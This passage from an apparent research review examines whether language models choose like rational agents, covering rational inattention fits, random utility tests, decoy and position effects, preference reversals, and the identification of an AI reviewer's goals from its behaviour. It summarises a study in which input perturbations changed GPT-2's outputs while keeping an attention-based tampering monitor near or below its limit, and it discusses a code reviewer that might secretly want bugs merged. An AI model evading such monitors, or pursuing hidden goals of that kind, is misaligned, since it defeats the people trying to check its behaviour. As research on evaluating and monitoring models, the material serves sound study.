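| λ, Gemini 2.5 | 0.540 | 0.518 | 0.556 | 0.680 |
| λ, Gemini 2.0 | 0.594 | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.850 |
| Noise scale | 0.594 | 0.295 | 0.439 | 0.556 |
| Noise exponent | 3.06 | 2.32 | 2.61 | 1.04 |

The first three columns use 1,000 comments and the last uses 400. Across the first three, λ changes little while the noise parameters change a lot. Zhao and Abdi take this as evidence that the fit separates a model's own decision strategy from the effect of the distortion.

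The fit mostly assumes that separation. Without distortion, q is zero by definition, and accuracy depends only on λ. The values for GPT-5.2 in the first three columns imply that it classifies 92.5%, 93.3% and 94.8% of undistorted comments correctly. The type of distortion can't affect these comments, so λ can't change much. The model also keeps λ the same at every level of distortion. If misspelled words are simply harder to read, λ should rise with the distortion, but the fit attributes all the lost accuracy to hidden hatefulness.

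Changing the sample affected λ much more than changing the type of distortion did. For the same equal mix, GPT-5.2's λ fell from 0.625 with 400 comments to 0.345 with 1,000, and it replaced GPT-3.5 as the model with the lowest information cost. The published figures for the smaller sample are also inconsistent. The fitted parameters predict that GPT-5.2 will be right on 83% of undistorted comments and 72% of those at the middle level of distortion, but the table of its choices gives 88.5% and 83.5%. Zhao and Abdi nevertheless describe the agreement as close.

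Noisy utility could also explain the falling accuracy. An agent that always knew whether the distorted comment looked hateful, but had fixed noise in its values, would become less accurate as distortion made more hateful comments look harmless. The fit uses only overall accuracy, so it can't distinguish this agent from one with limited information.

The types of error provide a little more evidence. Hiding more of the hatefulness changes the odds, and only the limited-information agent should respond by clearing more of the harmless comments. GPT-5.2 cleared 88% of harmless comments without distortion and 98% with every word distorted. This fits limited information, but it also fits a habit of answering "not hate speech" whenever the text is unreadable.

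Zhao and Abdi also report that all four models satisfied NIAS. They didn't test NIAC, because they never changed the payoffs, so the study has no direct test of costly learning. When a model saw several comments at once, one hateful comment made it more likely to call the others hateful. To reduce this effect, Zhao and Abdi grouped comments with the same true label. But each comment's neighbours then give clues to its label, so the answers aren't separate decisions at even odds.

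### Transformer attention and the rational inattention formula

In *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, Nguyen and Zhu (2026) look for costly attention inside the network. Transformers, the design behind most language models, use *attention* to weight how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. The network calculates these weights by scoring each token and applying softmax to the scores. Softmax has the same form as the modified logit formula with equal unconditional choice probabilities.

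Nguyen and Zhu show that these weights maximise the average score plus a constant times the weights' Shannon entropy. The choice probabilities of any logit noisy-utility agent maximise the same kind of sum. Nguyen and Zhu use the rational inattention formula but don't test the theory, because they don't vary a prior or payoffs, or collect state-dependent choice data.

Nguyen and Zhu use the formula to build a monitor for tampering. For each attention unit, the monitor measures how far attention is from resting on a single token. They measure safety by the largest change an attacker can cause in the model's next-word probabilities by slightly altering the numerical inputs while keeping the monitor's reading below a set limit. In a small test, they attacked two small, old models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M, while the models completed sentences with adjectives. One attack changed GPT-2's description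 of a laboratory from "open" to "closed". GPT-2 had more attacks than GPT-Neo-125M that changed the output a lot while keeping the reading near or below the limit.

The measure could be useful even if neither model behaves like a limited-information agent, as long as harmful tampering usually raises the monitor's reading. But Nguyen and Zhu point out that some changes to the inputs can alter the information that the tokens pass on without changing any attention score, and the monitor can't detect these changes.

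## Random utility models tested on language models

Softmax sampling fits a random utility model on any single prompt, so evidence of stable preferences has to come from comparing a language model's answers across prompts. Buchanan and Foster made such comparisons in June 2026 by asking twelve models to choose investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation between 10% and 55%. The models had to reply with a single letter.

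They read the scores of seven open-weight models directly. For the Claude and GPT models they estimated the odds from repeated answers to each menu, and for Gemini they mostly used the token probabilities that Google reports. None of the models reasoned before answering, and some, such as GPT-4o, dated from 2024.

Buchanan and Foster scored each model from 0 to 1 on six properties. Every model scored 1 on monotonicity, meaning it favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Every model also scored 1 on continuity, meaning its preference passed through indifference as one portfolio gradually improved. Only Llama 3.1 70B scored below 0.9 on completeness, with 0.758. Completeness is the share of probability that falls on the permitted letters. The models differed more on the other three properties.

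| Model | Transitivity | Same portfolio under both letters | Odds after adding a worse portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
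| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

Transitivity was high for nearly all of them, so their rankings rarely contained cycles. The third column comes from menus that listed the same portfolio as both A and B. The score is twice the average share of the less popular letter, so GPT-4o gave one letter about 99.5% of the time.

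That position bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it can decide choices between different ones. Buchanan and Foster showed each pair to the open-weight models in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position twice. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better on both measures. It happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of pairs that were equally good under the model's estimated preferences. When four small open models explained their reasoning before choosing, the position effect grew in all four, rising from 0.17 to 2.63 in log odds for Llama 3.1 8B.

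The last column measures how far the odds between two portfolios move when a third portfolio, worse than both, is added to the menu. A score of s is equivalent to a shift of log(2/s − 1) in the log odds. Qwen 3 14B's score of 0.322 is equivalent to a shift of 1.65, which would raise the chance of choosing one portfolio over the other from 50% to 84%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the equivalent shift is only 0.16.

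The figures for the Claude and GPT models are less reliable, because random error in the estimated odds can only lower this score. With 50 answers to each menu, a perfectly consistent model would score about 0.85 on average if the odds were even, and less if one portfolio was chosen nearly every time. The open-weight scores don't have this problem. Across the twelve models in the table, the correlation between sensitivity to position and sensitivity to the third portfolio is only about 0.24, although Buchanan and Foster say the two are strongly correlated. Gemma 2, for example, chose fairly evenly between the letters but responded strongly to the third portfolio.

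### Risk attitudes that depend on the wording

Buchanan and Foster also estimated each model's risk aversion. They valued a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ at μ − β(μ² + σ²), where a higher β means more risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.003 to 0.011.

Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. Under the formula, a model chooses the riskier one if its β is below 0.0064. Qwen 3 8B has a β of 0.0031, so it would choose the riskier portfolio, while Ministral 3, with a β of 0.0114, would choose the safer one. When Buchanan and Foster tried two other wordings of the prompt, Ministral's β fell to 0.0043 under both, which would make it choose the riskier portfolio. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 under one of the new wordings. An analyst who used only one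 wording could mistake an effect of that wording for the model's own risk preference.

Training can give a language model a chosen risk attitude, but it doesn't automatically make the model's choices stable across menus. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045. Training on the target values alone matched both almost exactly, but the score for the third option fell from 0.920 to 0.355 and 0.587. When they added penalties for responding to position and to dominated options, the score rose to 0.948 and 0.800.

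### Whether the shifts rule out random utility

A logit agent with fixed values would have scored 1 in the last column of the table, so these results rule out that agent. But correlated shocks can also change the odds between two options, so only a violation of regularity, in which adding an option makes an existing one more likely to be chosen, would rule out every agent with fixed values and fixed noise.

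Buchanan and Foster didn't report how often the models chose each of the three portfolios, so their results don't directly test regularity. But suppose two portfolios start at even odds, and adding a clearly worse third shifts the log odds between them by 1.65. The favoured one is then chosen more often than before, which violates regularity, unless the third takes over 40% of the choices. In the open-weight models' two-option menus, clearly worse portfolios lost by 6.1 in log odds on average, or a share of about 0.2%. Regularity therefore almost certainly fails for the more sensitive models when they are close to indifferent. This calculation is approximate because the reported odds are averages over several orders of the options.

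In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) offer firmer evidence from classification. They made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. Most of the texts were customer requests, such as questions to a bank. They first offered Jev the right label and its strongest rival, then added a third label. They repeated each call to measure random variation between runs and subtracted that variation from the result.

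Even adding a news topic unrelated to the request changed the log odds between the two original labels, typically by 0.20 to 0.23, although the topic received at most 0.1% of the probability. At even odds, a shift of 0.2 raises one label from 50% to 55%. Because the added label received so little probability, regularity must fail for some of these texts, although Rajput and colleagues didn't test it. The shift grew with the length of the list and reached about 1 with 255 labels.

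They also added a paraphrase of the wrong label, as in the red bus/blue bus problem. A fixed-value logit model predicts that the right label's average probability should fall from 65.6% to about 49%. It fell only to 64.0%, because the paraphrase took almost all of its probability from the wrong label. Jev still didn't treat the two wordings as equivalent, since it gave the paraphrase only about a third of their combined probability.

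This sensitivity depends partly on how a system computes its scores. Rajput and colleagues ran the same test on Kev-4B, which scores each label separately and then makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a label moved its odds by only 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.70 to 1.10 for a small Qwen model that had the whole list in its prompt. Kev-4B's odds stay nearly constant because its scorer doesn't take the other labels as input, so its good result isn't evidence of stable preferences.

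An engineer could get the same protection by asking the code reviewer a separate yes-or-no question about each option. With Jev, this removed nearly all of the menu's influence, but the label with the highest "yes" probability was right 8.7 percentage points less often than the label Jev chose from the full menu.

### Decoys and other context effects

The attraction effect is a more specific violation of regularity, in which adding an inferior option raises the probability of choosing the option it resembles. Rajput and colleagues found the opposite in Jev. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer lowered the probability of the wrong answer and moved the log odds towards the right one by 0.10.

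A traffic simulation in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) did produce a decoy effect. Agents guided by a language model first chose between two roads. Then a third road opened that was slightly more expensive than Road 2 and about four minutes slower. Only about 2% of traffic used the new road, but Road 2's share rose from 69% to 74%. In another setting, it rose from 55% to 66%. A model with fixed weights on time and money predicted no change in either case.

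Costly learning doesn't explain this well, because a road that is worse in every respect gives an agent no reason to learn more about the others. However, the shares are long-run outcomes of a simulation, so how the agents learn from earlier rounds may have contributed to the effect.

Context also matters when the menu stays the same. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that contextual cues substantially changed the choices of all 12 models it tested. Sensitivity to context remained high in frontier models, and step-by-step reasoning sometimes increased it. If too little reasoning caused this sensitivity, more reasoning should have reduced it. A theory of human choice predicts that the cues will change sensitivity to product features, but only a quarter of the model-cue combinations showed the predicted change. Similar shifts in choices may therefore have different causes in people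 and language models.

The effect of position doesn't have a consistent direction. Six of Buchanan and Foster's seven open-weight models tended to favour the first portfolio. But in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), coming first in a list of three products lowered a product's chance of selection by 16 to 37 percentage points in six models, including GPT-5 and o3, though the smallest effect, in Claude Sonnet 4, was not statistically significant. An analyst therefore has to measure the effect for each model and task rather than apply one standard adjustment.

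A variant of the decoy test could help separate these effects from a change in how much the agent chooses to learn. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) describes a *phantom* attraction effect in people, which occurs when the inferior option is visible but unavailable. The engineer could show the code reviewer the security alert and state that it is switched off. A limited-information agent would have no new reason to read the code, because it couldn't raise the alert whatever it found. If the reviewer accepted more changes anyway, the wording of the menu would be the likelier cause.

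### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

An agent with fixed values should also rank options the same way when the question takes a different form. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's rankings often change. Many people choose a gamble with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, but ask a higher price for the second gamble. A preregistered experiment has found the same *preference reversal* in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5.

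The experiment used 28 pairs of such gambles, some with nearly equal expected values. Each model was asked in separate calls which gamble it preferred and what it would charge for each, with every question repeated ten times. In the main format, choice and price disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 30.7% at the highest, and the rate fell in all four models.

Some disagreement is inevitable when answers vary at random. Let c be the probability that a model chooses the safer gamble and v the probability that it prices that gamble higher. Two independent answers then disagree with probability

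c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

If c and v are both 70%, this disagreement is 42%, even though choices and prices come from the same noisy ranking. The smallest disagreement possible under any pairing of the answers is the gap between c and v, which is zero here. In the experiment, this lower bound averaged 34.2% at the lowest reasoning setting and 27.1% at the highest.

The direction of the disagreement is further evidence against simple noise. When c and v are equal, both kinds of reversal are equally common. At the lowest setting, the models chose the safer gamble and priced the riskier one higher 38.9% of the time, and did the reverse 9.5% of the time. At the highest setting, the figures were 25.4% and 5.3%. The models therefore chose the safer gamble more often than they priced it higher, by 29 percentage points at the lowest setting and 20 at the highest. Random error in a sample of ten answers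 does not tend to create such a gap.

These averages rule out a model whose choices and prices are equally noisy, but not one whose prices are noisier. A model that favored the safer gamble by both methods, choosing it 82% of the time and pricing it higher 52.5% of the time, would produce the same two averages as the lowest setting. The low rate of disagreement on eight further pairs, in which one gamble was plainly better, counts against very noisy pricing. But prices for those pairs may have been further apart, so the same noise would have reversed fewer of them. A breakdown by pair would settle the question, since extra noise can bring v close to one half but can't make the model usually price the riskier gamble higher.

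The prompts gave every probability and prize, so missing facts can't explain the gap. A limited-information account would have to assume that the models are limited in how much they can calculate. The improvement with more reasoning is consistent with that, but limited calculation doesn't by itself explain why the errors mostly go one way. Another possibility, familiar from research on people, is that asking for a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while asking for a direct choice draws attention to the chance of winning.

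### Passing a consistency test

Tests with budgets have given more favourable results. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 points to divide between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. They used four pairs of goods: two risky assets, money now and money later, money for oneself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. They repeated the 25 decisions 100 times for each pair.

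The test checks whether an agent's choices contradict each other. If an agent buys one bundle when another would have cost less, it reveals a preference for the first. It contradicts itself if, at other prices, it buys the second when the first would have cost less. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* extends this rule to chains of bundles. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat shows that choices obey the axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function can explain them. The usual score is 1 when there are no contradictions. A score of 0.95 means that the contradictions disappear if the analyst ignores alternatives that would have used more than 95% of the budget.

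GPT-3.5's average score was above 0.997 in all four settings, and it did better than the 347 people in a parallel experiment. Changing the sampling temperature made little difference. But the score dropped significantly when Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, even though the available bundles were the same. It also dropped when GPT-3.5 had to pick from 11 listed bundles.

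An agent can score highly while knowing very little. A program that always spends half its points on each good gets a perfect score, because its choices maximise the product of the two quantities. It would split its points the same way if one good were worthless to its owner. An investor with a steady but false belief about which asset will return more can also pass, since its choices are the best ones given that belief. Failing the test is equally ambiguous, because contradictory choices could come from an agent that sometimes misreads the prices or from one that reads them correctly and adds random noise to its valuations.

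Andrews (2026) makes a strong case for such tests in *Revealed Rationality* but doesn't claim that they identify the source of an error. Theorems like Afriat's give necessary and sufficient conditions for rationality, so if a model passes, no other test of the same data can show that it is irrational in the relevant sense. Developers could therefore check consistency, or train for it, without knowing the right answers. Andrews stresses that a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible goals or beliefs. He also notes that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and that richer tests would be harder to pass.

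One test Andrews recommends, from Echenique and Saito, checks whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function can explain an agent's bets. He found no published work that applies it to language models. The test would be more demanding than a budget test, but it does not compare the agent's beliefs with the true state, so a consistently misinformed agent could still pass.

The same limitation applies to studies that fit utilities to a model's opinions about the world. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between outcomes such as a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a horse. They fitted a *Thurstonian* model, a random utility model with normal shocks, in which the probability of preferring outcome x to outcome y is

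Φ((m(x) − m(y)) / √(s²(x) + s²(y))).

Here m is an outcome's average utility, s² is the variance of its shock, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In Andrews's summary, they found that larger models broadly conform to expected utility but sometimes have unappealing goals. He considers the strength of this finding contested, because Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar still found substantial incoherence in a 2026 stress test.

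Even a perfect fit wouldn't distinguish noisy utility from limited information. A large s² for an outcome could mean that the model values it erratically, or that the model is unsure what the outcome would involve and imagines it differently each time. There is no correct choice to compare the answers with. Choices between pairs also can't test regularity, because that requires adding options to a menu.

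### Asking for beliefs and decisions separately

Medical cases with known diagnoses allow a more direct test. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on cases of structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying.

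The benchmark is an agent with both limited information and noisy utility. It forms a belief about the patient, calculates the expected utility of each action, and adds a random shock to each utility. Because the shocks don't depend on the patient's true condition, that condition can affect the action only through the belief. So if the agent's stated probability is its real belief, an analyst who already knows that probability shouldn't be able to predict the action any better by learning the true condition.

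Adding the true diagnosis to the stated probability improved predictions of the action by a statistically significant margin in all 16 combinations of model and task. In a separate check, the improvement ranged from nothing to 23%, and it was below 5% in nine combinations. For many combinations, then, the stated probability contained nearly all the information about the diagnosis that mattered for the decision.

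An imprecise report can also cause a rejection, even if the model hid nothing. Suppose the model correctly believes that some patients have a 40% chance of being ill and others a 60% chance, but reports 50% for all of them. If it diagnoses illness whenever its belief exceeds 50%, 60% of the patients it diagnoses will be ill, compared with 40% of the rest. The true condition then predicts the decision even though the model is rational and its only fault is an imprecise report. Such imprecision is plausible here because the stated probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across repeated runs.

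Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a higher stated probability made a positive diagnosis more likely relative to a negative one. They found no significant violations of this pattern in 15 of the 16 combinations, and GPT-5 with high reasoning had none in any comparison. Violations were more common when one of the actions was to defer. Those comparisons also rely on independence of irrelevant alternatives, so they can show violations even if the stated beliefs are accurate.

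In a follow-up, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same four models and similar cases to estimate the models' preferences. They assumed logit noise and looked for the utility losses from a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained each model's decisions.

The estimate depends heavily on the beliefs. An agent that must choose between two diagnoses should declare a patient ill when the probability of illness exceeds

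cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed illness).

If a model switches at a stated probability of 20%, the formula implies that it weights a missed illness four times as heavily as a false alarm. If its real belief at that point is 40%, the ratio is only 1.5. Yamin and colleagues found that adding random errors of about 10% to the stated probabilities barely changed the estimates, but that check doesn't cover a consistent bias like this one.

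They then calculated how often each model's decisions matched the best action given its probabilities and costs. The first column of figures uses the costs the models reported when asked, and the other columns use costs fitted to the models' decisions.

| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, model's own estimate in prompt | Fitted costs, true probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
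| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

The models described their own priorities poorly. The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because they are estimated from the decisions they are supposed to match. Some models also deferred in almost every case of a task, and a fit can easily match that behaviour by setting the cost of deferral close to zero.

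Yamin and colleagues next tried to change beliefs and values separately. When they told a model which costs to use, its fitted costs usually moved in the right direction but often fell short of the target or overshot it. The gains they had predicted by assuming full compliance correlated at 0.56 with the actual gains. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used costs fitted to the new decisions, partly because those same decisions determine the actual gains.

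The effect of giving the models the true probability of illness matched expectations less well. If an agent's values are fixed, better information should change its decisions only by correcting its beliefs. Predictions based on this assumption had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual gains. The correlation rose to 0.75 when Yamin and colleagues also let the models' values change, though the same caveat applies. The models acted as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis.

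The fitted costs also changed when the prompt contained only the model's own earlier estimate, which gave it no new information about the patient. If the model was already basing its decisions on that estimate, repeating it should have made no difference to either a limited-information agent or a noisy-utility agent with fixed values. An engineer who gave a code reviewer the probability of a bug in each change might see its decisions improve and conclude that it had lacked information, when the number had mainly made it more willing to give a verdict.

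## What choices leave undetermined and what other data add

So far the engineer has known, at least nominally, what a correct decision is worth to the code reviewer. Evaluators usually don't know this, so they have to infer what an agent wants from the same choices they use to find its mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's ignorance, noise and biases. They proved that any reward function can yield any behaviour, given a suitable planner, so choices alone don't determine the reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever reward function it receives. They had humans in mind, but the proof applies to any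 agent.

The code reviewer may therefore want sound code and sometimes miss bugs, or it may want bugs merged and be very bad at it. More reviews can't show which is true, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Preferring the simplest explanation can't strongly favour a sensible planner and reward function over absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they describe three absurd pairs with short programs. In the first, the agent has no goals and just follows its policy. In the second, it maximises a reward of 1 for doing exactly what its policy prescribes. The third reverses the sign of that reward and has the agent minimise it. Each program needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code. The program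 for any sensible pair must also generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter.

They have a weaker case that the sensible pair is longer, which they present as a conjecture. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias, people disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has found a simple way to derive such a pair from behaviour. But a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one. If the reviewer really estimates the chance of a bug and compares payoffs, a program that does the same may be the shortest way to generate its choices. The absurd pairs would then have to contain that program and would be slightly longer.

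Even so, preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out the reviewer that wants bugs merged. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves behaviour unchanged and adds only a few characters to the program, and which version is shorter can depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what agents are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

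### A taste for accepting or a belief that most code is sound

The ambiguity remains even if the engineer rules out absurd explanations. Suppose the reviewer accepts 87.3% of sound changes and rejects 51.8% of faulty ones. These are the figures for a limited-information agent with a mutual information cost and λ = 1 when 60% of changes are sound. If the engineer knows neither the reviewer's payoffs nor the odds it has in mind, all of these reviewers fit exactly:

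| Share of changes the reviewer believes are sound | Value of accepting a sound change | Value of rejecting a faulty change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 1.43 |

The reviewer in the first row prefers accepting. The one in the last row cares more about catching bugs but believes they are rare. The values in each row depend on P, the share of changes the reviewer expects to accept, given its beliefs. The value of accepting a sound change is the log odds of accepting one minus the log odds of P. The value of rejecting a faulty change is the log odds of P minus the log odds of accepting a faulty one. A noisy-utility agent also fits the choices if it knows the state, values both correct decisions at 1 and adds 0.927 to the value of accepting.

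The same problem arises without any learning. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he is well, her indifference implies that she thinks the chance is 82%. In general, an analyst can replace her beliefs with any others that give every state a positive probability, multiply her utility in each state by the old probability divided by the new one, and predict the same choices.

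### Assumptions and experiments that narrow the possibilities

If the observer knows the rewards, choices can reveal beliefs. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a study that estimated professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves, on the reasonable assumption that the players want to win.

When the rewards are unknown, the observer can assume a limit on how badly the agent does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies which rewards remain possible under such limits. Suppose the engineer assumes that the reviewer's average payoff is at most 0.35 below the best possible. This excludes a reviewer that earns 1 for each wrong decision, because its payoff would be 0.73 below the best, but all three reviewers in the table remain possible.

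Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward*, tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its rewards in some tasks. In simulations, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network they used to represent the planner was so imprecise that it lost more accuracy than it gained.

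Observing the agent in a second environment can also help. Rawat and Rust report a proof that two environments can identify an agent's rewards up to a constant, if the consequences of its actions differ enough between them. One environment isn't enough. Suppose the reviewer can run tests before its verdict. Ignoring discounting, adding 0.3 to the reward for running them and subtracting 0.3 from the reward for the verdict that follows leaves its choices unchanged. But if the test runner starts to crash half the time and sends the reviewer back to the start, a reviewer with the altered rewards would gain the extra 0.3 on every attempt and lose it on only half of them. An analyst who had picked those rewards would predict too much testing. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a related problem, in which behaviour only partly reveals an agent's beliefs about how the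 world works.

Tsakas's own solution is to ask about a *proxy*, something related to the state that the agent doesn't otherwise care about. The engineer could toss a fair coin to decide whether to run each change through an automatic repair tool, and tell the reviewer about the toss but not its result. The reviewer would then bet on whether the tool had been used, first assuming that the change is sound and then assuming that it is faulty. If those bets reveal probabilities of 60% and 20%, the reviewer must believe that 75% of all changes are sound, since 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5, the probability that the tool was used. It must also believe that 60% of unrepaired changes are sound. This works only if the reviewer accepts that the coin was fair and doesn't care about the tool once it knows whether the change is sound.

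Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, instead varies the agent's information. Choices under two information treatments, one strictly more informative than the other, can identify both beliefs and utilities that vary with the state. Signals must affect beliefs but not tastes, as UC Irvine's *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), a summary of Lu's talk on the theory, makes explicit. Language models may violate this assumption. Yamin and colleagues test for this by giving a model the true probability of illness and checking whether the costs implied by its decisions also change.

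A simpler check is to observe more than one decision that depends on the same belief. Yamin and colleagues point out that a rational agent's belief about a state should stay the same when its actions and payoffs change. The engineer could ask the reviewer to send each change to a short or a long test queue, where the short queue is better for sound code. A belief that most changes are sound should carry over to this task, unlike a taste for the word "accept".

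### Shifting payoffs and information costs separately

*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) shows how to recover payoffs and information costs without knowing the true state of each case. The method assumes Shannon costs and needs one variable that changes payoffs and another that changes only the cost of information.

Suppose the reviewer can accept a change or pass it to a human, which is worth 0. Accepting is worth

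α + δZ + Ω,

where Z is a bonus that the engineer announces and Ω is the part of the payoff that the reviewer must learn by reading the code. Wang calls Ω a taste shock. It differs from the shock of a noisy-utility agent, which already knows its shock when it chooses. The second variable, X, describes how the change is presented. It affects λ, the cost of a unit of information, but not the payoff.

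For each presentation, the engineer records how the acceptance rate rises with the bonus. Wang treats this curve as the distribution of a *switch point*, the bonus at which an imaginary reviewer would start to accept. Let V be the variance of the switch point, and C its covariance with the log odds of the acceptance rate at that point. If Ω has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and δ is positive, then

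δ²V + 2δλC = 1.

When information is free, the second term vanishes and V equals 1/δ². When information is costly, the reviewer relies more on the bonus, which it knows without reading, so the acceptance rate rises over a narrower range and V is smaller. The largest V across presentations therefore gives δ, and the equation then gives λ for each presentation. In this example, α is 0, δ is 1 and Ω is uniform:

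| | Free information | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate with no bonus | 50% | 50% |
| Acceptance rate with a bonus of 0.4 | 62% | 93% |
| Variance of the switch point, V | 1 | 0.072 |

For the second column, C is 0.464, so λ = (1 − 0.072)/(2 × 0.464) = 1. Once λ is known, Wang can also recover the whole distribution of Ω.

A noisy-utility agent with fixed values and noise would have the same curve for every presentation, and so would a limited-information agent whose information cost didn't change with the presentation. Wang rules out the second case by assuming that some presentations reduce this cost to almost zero. If λ were 1 for every presentation, V would always be 0.072, and the formula would wrongly give a δ of about 3.7 and a cost of zero, so the engineer would conclude that the reviewer knew its payoffs exactly.

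For an AI agent, the payoff variable could be a number of points for accepting, drawn at random for each change. The cost variable could be whether the relevant code is in one file or scattered over ten, or how much the agent loses for each token it uses. Either could fail in practice:

- The reviewer may take a large bonus as a hint that something is wrong with the code, or ignore the bonus altogether.
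- It may expect more bugs in scattered code, or dislike merging it, so the layout would affect more than the cost of information.
- A charge per token also makes it more expensive to write up a decision to pass the change to a human, so it changes payoffs too.
- Attaching a test log may tell the reviewer the answer instead of making the code easier to read.

The reviewer must also know the distribution of Ω and change what it learns when the bonus changes, which a network with frozen weights may not do.

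The method also needs a lot of data. Wang applied it to 137 job postings on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with the reward as the payoff variable and the clarity of the description as the cost variable. The estimated cost was 0.0033 when the description specified both the task and the workload, and 0.0134 when it specified neither, but both 95% confidence intervals ran from 0 to 8. When Wang instead assumed a particular family of distributions for Ω, the estimated cost was zero for every kind of description. We therefore can't tell from these data whether workers found information costly.

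### Tool calls and visible reasoning

Records of what an agent does before it chooses can narrow the possibilities further. Economists use decision times and search patterns this way. But Caplin warns that someone who buys information may not take it in, and may also learn things that the purchase doesn't show. Likewise, a reviewer can open a file and ignore it, or recognise a familiar bug without opening anything.

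Counting tool calls is most useful when the engineer varies the stakes. A limited-information agent has a reason to run more tests when a correct decision is worth more, but a noisy-utility agent that already knows the state does not. The engineer can then paste the same test results into the prompt at both low and high stakes and block further tool calls. If higher stakes had improved accuracy only by prompting more tests, the improvement should disappear. If it remains, either the noise matters less at higher stakes or the reviewer reads the results more carefully.

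If the number of tool calls doesn't change, the reviewer may have a fixed habit or may not have adopted the stated payoffs. The second explanation is plausible for language models, because the models in the penalty experiments kept answering almost every question even when a wrong answer would lose 100 points.

The length of the visible reasoning is harder to interpret because difficult cases tend to need more of it. Suppose a reviewer writes 200 words on easy changes and is right 95% of the time, and writes 800 words on hard ones and is right 60% of the time. Longer reasoning would then be correlated with lower accuracy even if every extra word helped. To measure the effect of length on accuracy, the engineer has to randomly assign reasoning limits for the same set of changes.

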